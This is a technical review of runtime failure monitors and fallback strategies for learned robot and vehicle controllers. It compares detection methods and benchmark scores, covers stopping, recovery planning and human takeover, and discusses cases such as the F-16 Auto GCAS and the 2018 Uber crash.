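Confidence measures are poor predictors of failure for robot actions. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested four of them on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that picks each movement from a fixed list of values. The model completed 51% of its runs on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long simulated tasks. The measures predicted failure with balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. One likely reason is that confidence about the next small movement reveals little about the outcome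 of a long task. The model can assign high confidence to a movement that takes the arm past a cup, or low confidence when choosing between two grasps that would both succeed.

Disagreement among several models can reveal uncertainty that one model's confidence hides. Developers train K copies of a network from different starting points and compute the variance of their outputs,

variance = (1/K) Σ (yₖ − ȳ)²,

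where yₖ is one copy's output and ȳ is the average. If five copies propose steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees, the variance is 0.4. At an unusual junction they might propose −15, 4, 20, 1 and −10 degrees. The average is then 0, which looks harmless, but the variance is 148.

Copies of a model trained on the same data can still agree on a wrong answer, and running five copies of a large model takes about five times as much computing as running one. Many monitors therefore draw several actions from one model and measure how much they vary. Unlike disagreement between copies, this variation is also large when the model has learned several good ways to do a task. In Park and colleagues' test, four methods based on repeated sampling reached balanced accuracies of 0.55 to 0.67 on tasks for which the monitor had example runs. These results are better than those from raw confidence, but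 the methods still make many errors.

### Distance from the training data

Other monitors use a network's internal features, usually the list of numbers that it computes just before its output. Developers pass the training data through the network and record the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new input with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

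d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance, d, accounts for how features normally vary and correlate. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but d² is about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), because the two features usually rise and fall together.

Park and colleagues tested this distance on OpenVLA too, along with a simpler method that finds the most similar stored examples. The table gives balanced accuracy for tasks on which the monitor had example runs and for new tasks:

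| Signal | Tasks with example runs | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the output | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Distance to the most similar examples | 0.76 | 0.64 |

On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance predicted failure no better than guessing. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument that a new task can produce unusual features whether the robot succeeds or fails, so the distance no longer distinguishes success from failure. This would be less of a problem for a robot trained for one fixed job than for a general household robot.

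### Plans that contradict each other

Many vision-language-action models predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, then take a new observation and predict a new sequence. The unused part of the old sequence covers the same period as the start of the new one. If the two repeatedly differ over that period, something may be wrong.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that combines two detectors. One, called STAC, looks for inconsistent behaviour, and the other uses a vision-language model to look for a lack of progress on the task. STAC samples many possible plans at each step and compares their distribution with that of the previous step's plans where the two overlap. Neither detector requires training on recorded failures.

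Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a cheaper version that needs only the plans the robot has already made. It averages the difference between the old and new positions, then divides by the distance covered in the overlapping part of the new plan. Suppose the old plan put the robot's hand at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three steps:

| New plan (cm) | Average difference (cm) | Distance covered (cm) | Score |
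|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 15 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 6, 5, 3 | 7.33 | 3 | 2.44 |

The division matters because a 1 cm mismatch is worse when the hand is moving slowly and precisely. Plans also change occasionally in good runs, so the monitor smooths the score, giving 90% of the weight to the previous smoothed value and 10% to the new score. This delays the monitor's response. If the score jumps from zero to a constant high value, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to pass half of that value.

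VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this score or a Mahalanobis distance passes its threshold. It computes the distance separately for each position in the plan, because features for later movements follow a different pattern. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two robot models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each model on each task. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of failures caught, so a score of 1 means that some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. Random alarms would get a score about equal to the share of runs that fail.

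| Task | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The robot model made a large difference, although some of the gap may come from different failure rates. STAC was even less predictable, scoring 0.98 for X-VLA on the cups task but 0.18 on the drawer task. A developer therefore cannot assume that a monitor that worked well on one robot will work on a new one.

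Combining plan consistency with feature distance made VLA-FAIL more dependable across tasks, but the combination could also do worse than one signal alone. On the kitchen task with π0.5, plan consistency scored 0.99, feature distance 0.62, and the combination 0.74. A rule that raises an alarm when either detector does will include the false alarms of the worse detector.

These scores also summarize performance across all possible thresholds, but a robot has to use one. Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful runs with an error allowance of 5%. With so few runs, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest score among them (rank 21 × 0.95, rounded up to 20), so one successful run with an unusually high score can make the monitor much less sensitive. On the blocks task with X-VLA, despite the area score of 0.86, the combined monitor caught only 52% of failures,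 though it raised no false alarms. Feature distance alone caught 7%.

VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. It is weak at detecting failures in which the robot confidently stops or carries out the wrong instruction, because the robot's plans then agree with each other and its features may look normal. A second model that watches the robot's progress, as in Sentinel, could catch these failures, but it is slow. Park and colleagues report that their small detector was more accurate than a vision-language monitor and more than 2,000 times faster.

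### Predictors trained on failures

If developers have recordings of failed runs, they can train a small network to predict failure directly. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) reads the robot model's internal features at each step and outputs a risk score. Developers apply conformal prediction to the scores of successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies during a run.

The guarantee behind that threshold covers false alarms, and it holds only if the successful runs used for calibration resemble those in use. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) calibrated SAFE under ordinary conditions, then tested it under different ones, with new objects, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. Their version, also called SAFECAST, adds runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. They also tested each addition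 alone to see which mattered.

They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and averaged it over nine threshold settings. The results on a real robot arm with two robot models were:

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Extra calibration data only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Extra training data only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
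| SAFECAST (both) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π0, SAFECAST improved on SAFE but did worse than a rule that predicts failure every time. That rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the failure rate, so its F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed. F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so the comparison favours constant alarms, although they would stop every run. Even at the loosest threshold setting, SAFE reached an F1 of only 0.59 and SAFECAST 0.67. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did slightly better than the constant rule.

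The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which plots failures caught against false alarms. For π0, SAFE scores 0.26 and SAFECAST 0.38. These scores can be compared with each other but not with areas from other papers, because Rajaprakash and colleagues add up the area only across the thresholds they tried. Their method gives the constant guess a score of 0, whereas guessing scores 0.5 in most studies.

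For π0, the risk score itself seems to have been a larger problem than the misplaced thresholds that Rajaprakash and colleagues emphasize. Changing only the training data raised F1 by 0.18, while changing only the calibration data raised it by 0.04. There were also few ordinary successful runs for calibrating SAFE on π0, at most 14. Adding a wider range of altered scenes and instructions generally gave worse results than adding simple distractors and rewordings.

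### Warning in time

A system's fallback determines how much warning it needs, but researchers first have to establish when a failure begins. SAFE's training labels do not record that moment. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the whole run a failure, including the good grasp.

Park and colleagues avoid this by training their detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, went frame by frame through recordings of 500 simulated runs for each of three robot models and marked when the robot first clearly went off course. Because such labelling is slow, they first trained their detector on rough labels computed from the robot's movements, then added exact labels for only the 15% of training runs about which the detector was least certain.

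They tested the detector on seven tasks that it had not seen, scoring each moment separately. The measure is the usual area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For each method, the table shows the better of two network designs:

| Robot model | SAFE | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| π0-FAST | 0.82 | 0.86 |
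| OpenVLA | 0.68 | 0.67 |

FailureSpot's average alarm came before the true start of the failure when the threshold was set for the best balanced accuracy. That is encouraging, but very early alarms may have offset late ones in the average. For whole runs of OpenVLA on new tasks, neither method was much better than guessing.

One warning sign is not enough, because the models in the recordings failed in different ways. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tended to swing about, and OpenVLA often stopped moving. A robot that repeats a grasp may have consistent plans, so a check for inconsistency can miss the failure. Before Ma and colleagues added exact labels, their detector for π0 scored 0.34 on average, well below guessing. It had learned to treat large or inconsistent movements as failures, but π0 made these movements more often in normal operation than during failures.

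*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) is designed to warn earlier by predicting the result of a movement before the robot makes it. Liu and colleagues first train a detector to recognize failure in camera images. A second network uses the current image features and the proposed movements to predict the features afterwards. The same detector scores the prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. When Liu and colleagues gave the second network movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67, so the prediction did depend on the proposed movements.

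The next table compares several monitors on LIBERO-10. Alarm time is how far into a failed run the monitor first raises an alarm, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A missed failure counts as 1.

| Robot model | Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER (novelty and varied actions) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 0.77 | 0.33 |
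| π0 | Diff-DAgger (uncertain actions) | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| π0 | SAFE | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| π0 | ReAP | 0.87 | 0.40 |

FIPER was the most accurate on OpenVLA but warned late, while Diff-DAgger warned early on π0 because it raised alarms almost indiscriminately. ReAP was slightly less accurate than FIPER on OpenVLA but warned much earlier. On π0, it had no clear advantage over SAFE on these two measures. Alarm time is an imperfect measure because an alarm in the first second of a run scores well even if the run goes wrong only in the last second. Ma and colleagues' frame-by-frame labels are therefore a better standard.

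On a real robot, ReAP reached balanced accuracies of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. Its prediction step added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the robot model took. STAC took 224 milliseconds in total because it samples many plans. Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not let them affect the robot, so the experiment did not test whether the warnings came early enough to prevent failures.

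### When failures are rare

In nearly all these experiments, a large share of the runs failed. A deployed system should fail far less often, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose a shuttle's perception fails in one trip out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good trips. In 100,000 trips:

- 100 trips contain a failure, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
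- 99,900 trips are good, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, with failure rate r, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of real alarms is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

If 46% of trips failed, as with OpenVLA in Ma and colleagues' recordings, the same monitor's alarms would be right 94% of the time. High precision measured on a failure-prone robot is therefore a poor guide to precision on a reliable one. In a shuttle service with 200 trips a day, the monitor would cause about ten needless stops a day and catch a real failure roughly once every five days. With about 50 false alarms for each real one, staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

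For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% without reducing detection. Demonstrating a rate that low takes thousands of successful runs, but several of the monitors above were calibrated on a few dozen at most. Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm would also help. If their errors were independent, 27% of their joint alarms would be real, but the pair would catch only 90% of failures. In practice, their errors are seldom independent, particularly when both monitors use the same network's features.

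A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. By Chow's rule, a 2% chance of failure justifies a stop if a failure is more than 50 times as bad as the stop. An alarm with a 2% chance of being right may justify slowing down for a few seconds, but it would not justify evacuating the passengers.

### Choosing where to intervene

Even a correct alarm does not show when a correction would help. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using language-model agents that complete computer tasks over many steps. They took 1,864 recorded runs and, at every step except the last, tried each of four kinds of correction, such as advice from a critic or an action chosen by a stronger model. After each correction, they let the agent continue to the end. The roughly 82,000 continuations show what each correction would have achieved at each step.

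The agents' uncertainty helped identify failing runs. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier that combined 14 uncertainty signals reached areas under the ROC curve of up to 0.73 and 0.71 for the two agents tested. But the signals that detected failures best were not the best at picking the steps where a correction helped. The rank correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for one agent and −0.41 for the other. The model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true was one of the weakest failure detectors, but it picked the steps where corrections helped most consistently. Even that signal was only weakly related to the size of the benefit.

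Intervening also harmed runs that would have succeeded. A correction at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effect of each correction, and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The monitor improved results in all 12 settings they tried, by an average of 7.8 percentage points.

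Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for robots, but the reasons for it are not specific to software. For example, the strongest signs of failure may appear after a cup has slipped, two seconds too late for the robot to adjust its grip. Repeating the experiment with a robot would require restarting the same run from many different moments, which is possible in a simulator but rarely with real objects.

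## What should the system do once it has declined?

Unlike an image classifier, which can simply return no answer, a shuttle moving at 10 m/s must still control its brakes and steering after it rejects its perception output. It could continue unchanged, but the usual response is to reduce motion. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights as typical fallbacks for automated vehicles, and notes the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk.

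That assumption fails for some machines. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, but it can wait by circling. At 20 m/s, with the 80 m turning radius from the geofence example, each circle takes 25 s and needs clear air 160 m across. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking humanoid robot to a balancing controller when it predicts a fall. Under the strongest disturbances, an average of 0.58 s passed between a confident prediction and the torso hitting the ground. That may be enough time for a protective movement, but it is too short to consult anyone.

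### What each fallback needs

The table gives rough requirements for the shuttle at 10 m/s, including its 0.3 s reaction time.

| Fallback | Time and distance | Sensing | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 5 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 2.8 s, 22 m | Its own speed | A hazard it can still avoid at the lower speed |
| Stop in lane, braking fully | 2.3 s, 13 m | Its own speed and the direction of the lane | Room for drivers behind to stop |
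| Pull over, braking at 1 m/s² | 10 s, 53 m | Free space beside the lane, and anyone approaching from behind | An empty shoulder or bay |
| Switch to a backup controller | One control cycle, then the backup's manoeuvre | Whatever the backup controller measures | A state from which the backup can recover |
| Go to a recovery region | The travel time | Its own position | A known safe place within reach |
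| Ask a person for advice | Seconds to minutes | Cameras and a data link | A safe place to wait |
| Hand over control | Seconds to minutes | A clear view for the person | An attentive person with working controls |

Stopping in lane needs the least sensing, but it moves part of the risk to the traffic behind. Suppose a car follows the shuttle at the same speed, 8 m back, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the shuttle brakes fully, the car hits it at a relative speed of about 7.5 m/s. If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s², the car stays at least 4 m behind, but the shuttle needs 25 m to stop instead of 10 m. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, report a similar result from earlier simulations of an urban road, where braking in a straight line could be unsafe when another vehicle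 followed. They argue that a manoeuvre made without regard to the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

The choice of fallback also determines how early the alarm has to come. With 2 m of clearance, full braking works from 15 m away, while pulling over needs 55 m, so an alarm at 30 m leaves enough room to brake but not to pull over. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns radio networks, calls it a common error to assume that a fallback can recover from every state that breaks no rule. It also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller it replaces. That seems too strict for the shuttle, which can stop with the same brakes if it brakes early enough.

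### Keeping options open during a wait

Suppose the shuttle sends an unusual scene to a large model, and the answer takes five seconds. If it holds its speed, it travels 50 m before it knows what to do, and then needs another 15 m to stop. The clear road it needs depends on how it drives in the meantime (assuming that any gentle braking starts at once):

| During the five-second wait | Distance covered | Speed at the end | Clear road needed |
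|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 50 m | 10 m/s | 65 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 37.5 m | 5 m/s | 43.5 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 25 m | 0 m/s | 27 m |

With an obstacle 40 m ahead, only the last of these leaves enough room. It also keeps other options available, such as a lay-by 30 m ahead, which would still be 5 m in front of a shuttle that had stopped but 20 m behind one that had held its speed. However, the shuttle slows for every false alarm, which is tolerable if the answer comes after one second but annoying if it takes five.

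### Fallback-safe predictive control

A controller can make this calculation continuously, before any alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents such a controller for robots that depend on a vision network. The method needs a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without measurements from the network. For example, a drone on the ground in a field with its motors off is in such a region because it doesn't need a camera to avoid a collision.

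In each cycle, the controller works as follows:

1. It makes a normal plan for the task, using the vision network's estimates.
2. It makes a fallback plan that ends in a recovery region and uses only the independent measurements. The plan must work for every disturbance, and every perception error so far, within stated bounds.
3. It gives both plans the same first command and sends that command to the motors.
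4. If the monitor raises an alarm in the next cycle, the robot follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise the controller plans again.

In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. The controller first kept a landing area on the near side within reach. It slowed the drone, then crossed once it had found a plan that could end on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, landed on the road. The tests used a perfect monitor, so they support the planning method but not failure detection.

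A second test included a real monitor. An aircraft taxied along a simulated runway, using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and sometimes met rain, snow or darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needed only the aircraft's speed as input. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the allowed risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

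The probability that a whole run stays safe is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D.

Here δ is the allowance used to set the alarm threshold, and n is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed. D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 0.08, n = 49 and D = 0, the guarantee is 90%. A guarantee of 99.9% would need at least 1,000 recorded failures, which are difficult to collect for a system that seldom fails. D is also hard to bound without further assumptions, and is likely to be large for failures nobody anticipated.

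### AESOP

A drone may have several recovery regions and need to choose the one that suits the situation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with AESOP, a system that combines a fast check with a slow one.

For the fast check, an object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a vector of numbers, e. The software compares this vector with the stored vectors eᵢ from earlier normal operation. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

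s = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖),

so the score is high when nothing similar is on record. The team's text-based tests put the threshold where 95% of normal observations fall below it. About 5% of ordinary scenes then trigger the slow check, which is acceptable only if a trigger costs little.

In the slow check, a large language model reads the same description and decides whether to continue or which recovery region to use. Meanwhile, the controller keeps a recovery plan for each available region. The plans share the same commands until the model's time limit, then diverge. The robot follows the shared commands while it waits, which usually slows it down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the model answers within the limit, the robot can still reach whichever region the model picks.

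In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP brought the drone to the region the model chose every time. Fallback-safe control, which does not allow for the model's delay, succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and a controller that planned its recovery only after the danger had been identified succeeded in 15%. The comparison shows how much the delay matters, but it does not measure whether the model chose the right region. In a separate text-based test of when to intervene, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning missed 11% of the dangerous anomalies and intervened in 10% of the harmless ones.

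The time limit is more doubtful than the controller. The simulation allowed 1.5 s for an answer, but on the team's drone hardware GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 s, both with step-by-step reasoning. These are averages, and the guarantee needs an upper limit. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if the answer is late. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends setting a fixed time limit and switching to a smaller model or a shorter answer when time is nearly up. For the shuttle, the simplest rule for a late answer would be to finish stopping.

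### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

Later work does the slow reasoning before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which looks for places to land and lists possible dangers while the robot is operating normally. On a drone, finding landing places took 5.8 s, and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone only had to check locations against the stored dangers, at 0.011 s per check, and plan a path, which took 1.28 s on average. A shuttle would still travel 13 m during that planning.

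FORTRESS recognizes danger by comparing a description of what is near a location with phrases such as "near human" or "high temperature". This lets it treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard. Its accuracy depends heavily on which model compares the phrases. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, one model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and another 0.73. On descriptions of scenes around boats, the first scored 0.72 and the second 0.97, so a developer would have to test the models again for each new setting. Stored landing places can also go out of date, since a roof that was empty ten seconds ago may have people on it now.

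*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts AESOP's approach to boats. The software draws numbered paths over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or has the boat hold its position. A remote operator can override it with a joystick at any time. In 40 harbour scenes with fires, divers' flags, people overboard or unusual signs, the best model chose a path acceptable to most human raters 68% of the time, taking 16 s. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes. With so few scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap (52–80% and 31–60%).

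Models were better at describing the danger than at choosing a path away from it. One model described scenes in 6 s almost as well as the best model did in 59 s, so waiting longer may improve the description only a little. The team also ran the whole sequence five times on the water, from a manually triggered alert to an operator taking over. The model took about 30 s to answer. In that time, the boat travels 15 m at its fallback speed of one knot, while the shuttle would travel 300 m.

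The scene may change before a slow model answers. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) has a language model attach conditions to its driving plan, some that must stay true and others that cancel the plan as soon as they occur. A faster program checks them as the car moves. For the shuttle, a plan to pass a parked van might hold only while the oncoming lane is empty. This handles changes covered by the listed conditions. It does not help if the model misjudged the scene initially, as the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL did in *FailSafe* (2025), where it labeled every robot run "no failure", including the failed ones.

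### Trying again

A robot arm at a table usually has more choices than a vehicle, because many of its errors are reversible. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists retrying a limited number of times, returning to an earlier safe state, switching to a lower-risk mode, replanning and handing control to a human. The choice should depend on what caused the failure. *ForkCast* (2026) gives two examples: moving the camera may help when an object is hidden, while the arm has to correct its movement when an object has been knocked aside. Each time the robot finishes a short sequence of movements, the paper's method compares these repairs with continuing.

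*RESCUE* (2026) describes a way to test whether an alarm comes while an intervention can still work. The researchers save the complete state of the robot and its controller at intervals during a run, then return to each saved state and try every available intervention. For each one, they estimate the chance of finishing the task in the time left and the expected overhead, including resets, delays and retries. The recoverability horizon is the last moment at which some intervention still works. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on software agents. In robots, it would identify a monitor that detects every failure but does so too late, such as one that detects a dropped cup only after it has broken.

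### Handing over to a person

People need time to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover takes more than 20 s even in simplified scenarios. Survey answers suggest that it takes minutes on merchant ships, partly because crew members have to walk to the controls. These figures do not transfer directly to cars, because a driver already behind the wheel should be faster, but the driver must still notice the alert, understand the situation and choose a response.

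Operators find it harder to stay attentive when little happens. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, expect remote operators to make more errors when a sudden, demanding task follows long inactivity, perhaps while they supervise several vehicles with incomplete data. A controlled study cited by Christensen and colleagues found that operators performed worse with three vessels than with one, and that having 20 s instead of 60 s to respond affected the outcome. Adding operators helps only if requests arrive at different times, and the San Francisco blackout showed that they can arrive together. If 100 vehicles send requests at once and five operators need 30 s for each, the last answer comes after ten minutes.

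The SAE taxonomy distinguishes two forms of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice, such as a suggested path around roadworks, and the vehicle's own system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time, so delay matters more. If the video takes 0.2 s to arrive and the command takes 0.1 s to return, the shuttle moves 3 m during those delays, and farther while the person reacts.

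Both forms need a fallback for when the connection fails. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that calls for help because roadworks lie outside its operational design domain. If the link drops partway through, the vehicle is left without guidance in a place its own system was not designed for. They consider a sufficiently reliable mobile connection almost impossible to guarantee, so they propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system could bring the vehicle to an adequate stop without the link. That seems the right test, although it excludes some of the difficult places where remote help would be most useful.

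### When the fallback needs the failed sensor

If dirt on the camera caused the alarm, the shuttle cannot use that camera to find a gap at the roadside. A remote operator who sees the same image has the same problem. AESOP has a similar weakness, because its fast and slow checks both rely on descriptions from one object detector. If the detector misses a drone parked on the landing pad, neither check can respond to it. In a driving simulation, Sinha and colleagues gave their text-based monitors correct object lists, so the main results from that simulation do not include this kind of error.

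Fallback-safe control lists the measurements that remain trustworthy and lets the fallback use only those, which limits the available fallbacks. With only wheel speed, the shuttle can brake but cannot be sure of following a bend, though it may be able to pull over if it also has a separate lidar. The stored plan also relies on the last good picture of the road, which becomes less useful with every metre travelled, so a short fallback is safer than a long one when vision has failed. The guarantee holds only if the remaining measurements are correct, and a common-cause failure could affect them too.

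### Returning control to the learned component

When an alarm stops, that is weak evidence that its cause has gone. For instance, a monitor that looks for contradictions between successive plans may stop raising alarms because the shuttle is standing still. As with Simplex switching, a minimum waiting time prevents chatter, but the shuttle should also check the cause of the alarm before it resumes. If glare triggered the stop, the shuttle should check that the glare has gone or that another sensor can cover the affected area.

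The methods above differ in whether and how the system resumes normal operation after an alarm. Fallback-safe control provides no way to return. AESOP resumes if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) finds the last frame in which a vision-language-action model's internal features looked familiar, then runs the model forward from there on synthesized images, without first moving the robot back. This preserves finished work, but it relies on the synthesized images being close enough to reality.

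Road rules are stricter about when a vehicle may resume. Under the EU regulation that Kröger and Brettin quote, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes. In Germany, the remote operator reviews the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and suggests another if the vehicle requests one.

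Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons an autonomous vehicle might stop, from flash ice to passengers' behaviour, and found that the rules give little guidance on what to do when the cause remains. A shuttle that has lost its spare power supply can still drive, but one more fault could disable it. Leaving it in a live lane exposes it to traffic, while moving it 200 m to a car park means driving without a backup. The operator has to compare those two risks, often with only the data the damaged vehicle can send.

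## What has happened when these safeguards were used on roads and in aircraft?

### A fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and a pilot who faints in a dive may have only seconds before the aircraft hits the ground. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so Auto GCAS takes over the controls.

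It works like a Simplex switch with a human pilot as the main controller. The software has a fixed recovery manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at about 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity). It repeatedly simulates this manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and compares the simulated path with a stored terrain map. The system does nothing as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When the path is about to cut into that margin, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

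The height at which the system acts therefore depends on the dive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s in a 30° dive. It loses 100 m of height in the 1 s it takes to roll level. Gravity offsets about 1 g of its 5 g pull, so the remaining 4 g curves the path with a radius of about 1,030 m, and the aircraft loses another 140 m as it levels out. With a margin of 50 m, the system has to start about 290 m above the ground. In a 60° dive at the same speed, it has to start at about 740 m. A fixed trigger height of 740 m would protect both aircraft, but it would interrupt the shallower dive 4.5 s earlier than necessary.

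F-16 pilots practise attacks close to the ground, so if the system took over whenever the ground was near, it would disrupt ordinary training and pilots would want it switched off. The developers therefore made doing no harm the system's first priority, not impeding the pilot its second, and preventing collisions its third. The system acts so late that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot can override it.

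By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In a cockpit recording that became public in 2016, a student passes out in a hard turn and the aircraft dives while the instructor shouts over the radio to recover. The system rolls the aircraft level and pulls it out of the dive. Saves like this are unusually easy to count because the flight data show an aircraft heading for the ground with nobody flying it.

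Auto GCAS is probably the best evidence that a runtime safeguard can save lives, but the conditions were favourable. The terrain is mapped and does not move, one manoeuvre works in nearly every case, and no neural network has to recognize anything. Auto GCAS cannot prevent mid-air collisions because a terrain map does not show other aircraft.

### Uber's suppressed braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

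| Time before impact | What the automated system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 1.5 s | Changed the classification repeatedly, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 s | Predicted that the object would be partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Found that steering would not avoid a collision, and began a one-second suppression of braking |
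| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian from roughly 100 m away, about three times the distance the car needed to stop. The system failed to use this margin because each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it couldn't determine that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

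Uber had added the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. When the system detected an emergency, it waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would alert the operator and slow gradually.

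The second rule is hard to defend because it depends only on whether braking can prevent a collision, not on how much braking would reduce the impact. At 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 21 m from Herzberg and travelling at about 18 m/s. If it had reacted in 0.3 s and braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², it would still have hit her, but at about 10 m/s instead of more than 17 m/s, and with about a third of the energy.

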